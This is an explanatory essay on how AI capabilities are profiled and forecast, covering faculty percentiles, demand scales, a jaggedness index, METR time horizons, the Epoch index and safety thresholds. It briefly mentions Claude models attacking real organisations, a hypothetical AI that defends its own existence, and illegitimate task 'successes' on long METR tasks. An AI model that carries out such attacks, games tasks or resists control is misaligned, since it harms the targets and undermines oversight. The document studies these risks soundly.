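They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Each faculty needs several kinds of task, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks should be unpublished, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The human sample should be representative of adults with at least the equivalent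 of a high-school education, and they should get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The system's score for a faculty is then its percentile among these people:

percentile = 100 × (people the system outperforms ÷ people in the sample)

The output is a percentile for each of ten faculties, with an estimate of its uncertainty, and no total. Without a total, strengths in one faculty can't hide a zero in another. Strengths can still hide weaknesses within a faculty, because the simplest way to score "perception" is to average over many tasks, and a system could be excellent at transcribing speech but hopeless at counting objects.

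Burnell and colleagues suggest two milestones: scoring above the human median on all ten faculties, and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. The first is much more demanding than matching an average person. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. A system that falls below the median on one or two faculties may therefore be no more uneven than most people. The second milestone is hard to measure because only two people in a sample of 200 would be above the 99th percentile, and the result would depend heavily on those two.

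The framework is only a plan so far. Burnell and colleagues profile three hypothetical systems and no real ones. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that researchers still have much to learn about how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

They also want to test whole systems, with their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose what is inside them. This is closer to how people use AI, but it makes the categories harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events instead measures how well it searches. The software around the model can also change the score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's interactive puzzles.

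### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started from the questions instead of the systems, writing 18 scales for what a question can require. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, which means that the question doesn't require the ability, to "5 or above".

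GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on the levels. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The ratings showed that benchmark names can mislead. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required substantial levels of several other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding.

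To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher and plot the system's success rate against the level of demand. They then fit an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))

Here k is the steepness of the curve, and the ability is the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it got 62% right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. New AI systems don't change the ability either, because the calculation uses only one system's answers, whereas an IQ or a general factor depends on who else took the test.

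The profile can then help explain and predict results. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. This resembles the simple model of dangerous acts, in which a system needs every ability above some minimum, except that here the minimums are estimated from the ratings.

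To predict success more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each of 15 AI systems, using the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these models with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler method based on the meanings of the question's words. The table gives the probability that a predictor rates a question the system got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5.

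| Test questions come from | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the demand ratings grows as the questions become less familiar, which is when predictions are most useful. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success were off by about four percentage points on average. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but that figure probably comes from the predictor's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o in this kind of comparison on familiar tasks. If so, it means that the predictor put 88% of pairs in the right order, not that 88% of its predictions were right. On new benchmarks, its score for GPT-4o was 0.83.

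Predictions were worse for the strongest system, OpenAI's o1, for which the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge such models, and today's models are much stronger than o1. They propose a further scale from 5 to 10 for the hardest questions. The existing scales also cover only text, and the battery has few questions on space or social understanding. Above all, the method predicts success on single questions, and nobody has shown that the ratings can predict success at planning and carrying out an attack, which takes days and many steps.

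Six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, which gives some support to defenders of a single number. A profile may need fewer entries than its designers first think.

### A number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues, whose idea of a smooth human baseline came up earlier, turned it into a measure they call the jaggedness index. For each task, they take the number of human standard deviations between the model's score and the human mean:

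z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

They then clip extreme values, so that one spectacular result can't dominate. With a limit of 3, any z above 3 becomes 3 and any z below −3 becomes −3:

z′ = max(−3, min(3, z))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped values over the N tasks in the profile:

J = √(sum of (z′ − mean of z′)² ÷ N)

A system whose level relative to people is the same on every task gets 0, however high or low that level is. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two of Google's models and two tests: the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

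| | AIME score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z for AIME | z for ARC-AGI-1 | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both z-scores are about 1.50 from their mean of 0.49, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, both are 0.91 from their mean of 1.38, so J is 0.91. The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its scores are closer together because it improved more on the puzzles.

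Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it does not show that Gemini became more even in general. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. The comparison groups also differ. People who take the AIME have usually qualified through an earlier competition, so they are much better at mathematics than most adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make J 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

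The tests' maximum scores cause another problem. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean on the AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a system with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47 and look somewhat jagged. This is already close to happening, since ARC Prize lists a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-6 in September 2026.

Clipping can also hide unevenness. A system that is 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 10 on another gets a J of 0, as if it were perfectly even, but would get 3.5 without clipping. A system's strongest abilities may be its most dangerous, and clipping hides how far they exceed the limit. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative based on medians, which are less sensitive to extreme results.

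Even without clipping, J would not show which abilities are strong. A model that excels at finding software flaws and is poor at poetry can have the same J as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the index loses detail and propose using it alongside the full profile.

### The case for a human baseline

All four methods rely on human categories to some degree. Hendrycks and Burnell took their lists of abilities from research on the human mind. Zhou and colleagues also drew on studies of animals and AI, and dropped human concepts, such as processing speed, that they thought were uninformative about machines. However, people still have to be able to understand their scales. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of abilities open and define unevenness by comparison with people.

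A profile may leave out abilities that people don't have, which Morris and colleagues call an "anthropomorphization trap". Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list, and say some already have, such as generating images directly or perceiving distances with laser sensors. Their list does include one unusual category, the direct perception of text, because a language model takes in words without seeing or hearing them. But neither their ten faculties nor Zhou's 18 demands include working as a thousand copies at once, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack.

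The jaggedness index has a mathematical version of this problem. If no person can do a task, the human standard deviation is zero and z has no finite value. The index then clips z to 3, so an ability that no person has gets the same score as one found in about one person in 700.

A profile can also list practical skills, such as programming or persuasion, instead of cognitive abilities. Morris and colleagues propose this as one option, and their example with the two Gemini models treats mathematics and visual reasoning as practical skills. Such a list is easier for users and companies to interpret, but any short selection from the about 14,000 skills in a European classification of occupations would be hard to justify. They also discuss listing the tasks people use AI for. This list would suit policymakers, but by definition it lags behind what AI can do.

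Despite these problems, Morris and colleagues defend the human baseline because many concerns about safety and usability involve differences between what people and models can do. This argument is strong for misuse. If only a few hundred specialists can carry out some harmful step, a model that can do it as well as they can could let many more people attempt it. Here the right comparison is with experts, which Morris and colleagues recommend for skills such as programming when the concern is cybersecurity. Policymakers also need to know where AI will replace workers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities is more likely to work alongside people, who can do what it can't, whereas a system with even abilities might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than people and then replace them quickly.

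These reasons justify comparing AI with people one ability at a time, but not assuming that AI abilities come in human combinations, which is the mistake people make when they give an AI a mental age. A system's virology percentile is useful to a biosecurity official even if it implies nothing about the system's ability to plan.

### What a profile says about the next ability

A profile shows where a system is weak, but not which weaknesses will shrink first. In 2023 GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains: reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. Two years later GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in reasoning, 6 in hearing and 4 in vision, but still scored zero in memory storage. Forecasters couldn't have predicted from GPT-4's scores alone that memory storage would lag. They would also have needed to know what developers were working on and how hard each problem was.

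Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their score can be used to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can run a complex cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and one that can sustain itself and defend its own existence. A system with a total score of 57% could have any of these capabilities or none. Burnell and colleagues don't forecast the order in which their ten faculties will reach the human level.

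With Zhou's method, someone could rate a dangerous task on the 18 scales and see which of its demands the best current system doesn't meet. The results also suggest which changes in AI development improve which abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Training models to reason step by step improved their logic, their mathematics and their ability to pick out relevant information. More surprisingly, it also improved their ability to understand other people's minds, although only about 300 questions tested this. A forecaster who expected companies to focus on reasoning rather than size could have predicted faster gains in logic than in knowledge. The forecast would still need a rate of improvement for each ability, which the method doesn't supply.

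Morris and colleagues come closest to proposing a forecast. They want developers to calculate J for each new model, and suggest that a large change could be an early sign of safety problems. They also suggest tracking which peaks are growing fastest, so that society can prepare the sectors most at risk, such as power grids and banks. Tracking peaks is the better idea, because J can fall while a dangerous ability improves if the system's weaker abilities improve faster. Gemini's J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 even though its mathematics improved.

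Extrapolating the separate abilities is hard. Gemini's z-score on the visual puzzles rose by 1.49 from one model to the next. Another rise of that size would take it to 1.96, but a perfect score on that test corresponds to a z-score of only 1.57. Extrapolation needs a measure that can keep rising as AI improves, and enough successive models to show a trend.

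## Forecasting from tasks, indices and thresholds

The best-known measure for extrapolating AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon still compares AI with people, but only on particular tasks, so it gives no reason to assume that the system can do everything else a person of that ability could do.

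### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR, which pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

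chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t ÷ h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for the original tasks, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a two-hour horizon would then have a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its chance would reach 80% on a 24-minute task and 99% on a task of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the 36-second figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

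A system's performance can vary widely even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, but it is also easy to misread as the time an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The Claude models that attacked real organisations for 10 to 34 hours did not show a 34-hour horizon by doing so. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do an employee's day of work, because the people METR times are new to each project. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. In *Nobody is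 Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object that METR publishes one human time per task even though people's times vary so much.

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed defining AGI by task duration. A system is a one-minute AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have one minute for each, and a one-hour AGI if it does so when they have an hour. This replaces a single threshold with a series of them, but each requires breadth across cognitive tasks, which METR's measure does not. A system can therefore have a one-hour horizon on software without being a one-hour AGI, or even a ten-minute one. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little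 over 40%.

### The figures in 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

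*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

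The horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report on early 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. METR also rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are rough. In January, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. Estimates also depend on the statistical analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

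The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. When horizons double every 3.6 months, that error shifts a forecast date by only about four months, while choosing the wrong domain can shift it by years.

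### The same growth rate and different dates

METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. In spring 2025, horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

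If growth is steady, the wait for a given level is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Here is the wait for an eight-hour horizon in two domains, with round numbers based on METR's:

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Doublings needed | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Months needed | 9 | 32 |
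| Date reached | December 2025 | Late 2027 |

The lag is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(50), or about 23 months, whatever the target. If both domains doubled every two months instead, computer use would still be 50 times behind at any moment, but it would reach each level only 11 months later. Faster progress can therefore shorten the lag without narrowing the 50-fold gap.

The software date was about right, since the record time horizon passed eight hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The computer-use date is much less certain. METR had few benchmarks with such short horizons and did not know whether those domains would catch up or stagnate. OSWorld attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so one better tool might close much of the gap at once, and a smooth curve would not predict that jump.

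In some domains, a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which mostly shows that longer videos aren't much harder. Persuasion may have the same problem, because a conversation that changes someone's mind doesn't have to take longer than one that fails.

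Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

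Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is just as large in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on their internal tasks. Naam compared those results, at 80% success, with horizons estimated from the same models' general capability scores. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's figures imply actual horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison depends on converting one score into another, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil. Still, only very large conversion errors could explain a factor of 33. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor represents about a year and a half of progress, provided that AI improves as fast on real work as on benchmarks. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly on real work.

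### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score, solves a different problem. Old benchmarks are too easy for new systems and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones, so many systems have never taken the same tests. The index joins the tests through systems that have taken more than one of them, using this equation:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

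Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and System A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The equation places A two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. System B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark and one unit above A. We can predict that B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks.

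Epoch AI's index uses no human scores, so its values don't correspond to a human age or percentile. Its zero point and units are conventions. GPT-5 first scored 2.7, then 150 after Epoch AI changed the scale. That 150 is unrelated to an IQ of 150, so a reader can't infer what else the system can do by imagining a student with the same score.

The index is good at ranking systems and predicting other broad measures. Its scores correlate well with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. In April, before METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar general score to predict that the model would have a horizon of about 16 hours. That score and the time horizon had been very closely related across 14 earlier models (R² = 0.977, where 1 is a perfect fit). But METR's tasks were not reliable above 16 hours, so METR could not have distinguished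 a correct forecast from one that was much too low.

For a narrower ability, the index can be a poor guide, as *TasteVal* showed for planning AI experiments.

### A vertical axis without natural units

A graph of the index over time looks fairly straight, while a graph of time horizons curves steeply upwards. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two show essentially the same progress. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of ability.

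METR's own data can produce either shape. Lewis found that every six percentage points on the share of tasks completed corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Four invented systems, released four months apart, show the effect:

| System | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 hour |
| B | 56% | 2 hours |
| C | 62% | 4 hours |
| D | 68% | 8 hours |

The share of tasks rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially. The forecast depends on which kind of growth we assume. If the horizon keeps doubling, it will reach 32 hours in eight months. If each new system instead adds four hours, as D did, reaching 32 hours will take two years.

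METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, which is evidence of repeated doubling. Lewis objects to treating hours as amounts of ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If hours measured ability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

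Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in task length may come from how long people take on harder problems. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time it takes them tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. A steady gain in AI ability would then produce an exponential gain in task length, and the trend would reflect human effort as much as AI.

Doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

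The apparent speedup of 2024 may be partly an artefact as well. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index that came out from 2024 onwards separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks, and many test the kind of reasoning that new models were good at. METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. Both measures could have started rising faster for that reason, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of a speedup than it seems. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, however, and the same data would appear if progress really had accelerated.

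Forecasters can still predict dates, because stretching an axis changes the shape of a curve but not the day it crosses a given level. A prediction that an AI system will complete a particular 32-hour task by June 2027 will be right or wrong whatever the axis. But the axis affects how forecasters arrive at the prediction, and whether "twice as fast" or "halfway there" means anything.

Lizka Vaintrob, who has made the same objection, would use most benchmark scores only to rank systems or record milestones. To measure amounts, Vaintrob prefers quantities that mean something outside the test, such as how much faster people work with AI, how many steps ahead an agent can plan, or how much money agents earn. Another suggestion is to test how well forecasters can predict the order in which AI will complete different tasks, an order that school-age labels get wrong.

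Vaintrob counts time horizons among the natural measures, but Lewis does not. Lewis thinks money is the least bad summary and, for a particular risk such as cyberattacks, would look at incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws. These measures are closer to what people care about, but they can be slow to respond, and incidents show up only after harm has been done. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies found that AI's effect on software engineers' speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

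### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold in a developer's safety framework sets a level for one danger and commits the developer to a response if a model reaches it. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra because of its cyber abilities, not its general level of ability.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from automating the research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

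A threshold can be defined by a number and still be hard to apply. Early in November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, concluded from that study that the company had already crossed it. The threshold lies in the middle of METR's wide range of plausible speedups. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

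The problem with the vertical axis also affects this threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This means that capabilities improved twice as fast only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in both periods. A threshold that names a task, such as breaking into a specified kind of system without human help, doesn't depend on this assumption.

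Forecasters can use thresholds to decide which events to forecast, but thresholds don't include dates. They are most useful when the developer sets them somewhat below the point of danger, so that there is time to prepare a response before a model becomes dangerous.

### Questions with a date

Forecasters can also ask whether a specified event will happen by a specified day, rather than project a curve. Early in 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. As Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Recent progress had perhaps been faster, so Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

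Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was already more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the year. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's range. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate. An outcome at the edge of a 60% range is a small miss, but Cotra's forecast erred on the slow side even though Cotra follows these measurements closely and had already allowed for faster growth.

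Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so. The forecasts about biology also included one large error in each direction.

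A simple way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a time horizon above 40 hours scores 0.04 if it stays below and 0.64 if it goes above. We learn little about the forecaster from one question, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. Forecasters can use the average score over many questions to judge whether the probabilities are reliable and to compare methods, including those that start from a school age.

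### How the four compare

A useful forecast of danger should be possible to prove wrong, distinguish one danger from another, and come early enough for people to act on it.

| Method | Can a prediction fail? | Does it separate dangers? | Does it give early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes, if the tasks and success rate stay fixed | Only with separate tasks for each danger | Yes, while the trend holds |
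| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, for a future score | No | Only of general progress |
| Capability threshold | Only with a date and a clear test | Yes | Only if the level is below the danger |
| Dated question | Yes | If it names the danger | If someone asks it early enough |

The methods work better together. A threshold specifies a danger and the level of capability at which it arises, a time horizon in the relevant domain gives a rate of progress, and a dated question turns these into a prediction that can be proved wrong. The index helps check whether AI as a whole is speeding up, which a curve based on a dozen long tasks might miss.

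Dated questions have the best record on the first test, but they depend most on their writers' imagination, because nobody can score a forecast about a danger that no one thought to ask about. A broad index has some value here, since a sudden rise can prompt people to look for new dangers before they can name specific ones.

### Separate curves or one general trend

METR's comparison gives some reason to draw a separate curve for each domain. A forecaster who applied software's four-month doubling time to self-driving would have expected an eightfold improvement in a year, but the measured rate of 0.6 doublings a year gives about 50%. For computer use, the software growth rate would have been about right, but a forecaster who also used the software starting point would have been almost two years too early.

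There is also evidence for a general trend. Donahue's prediction for Mythos Preview used a general score to forecast performance on software tasks. A curve for a single domain can become outdated quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks did within months. Each separate curve is also based on less data, so a forecaster with three or four results in one domain may do better to use a growth rate from elsewhere and estimate only the starting point.

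METR's comparison describes past trends and does not test which approach predicts later results better. A fair test would fit one general trend and a separate curve for each domain to results up to some date, then compare their errors on models released afterwards. It should include a middle option, in which all domains share a growth rate but have their own starting points. The hardest part would be finding enough data for the domains where AI is weakest. METR points out that the date of full automation in AI research or the wider economy will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires. Its own benchmarks mostly cover skills that AI is already relatively good at.
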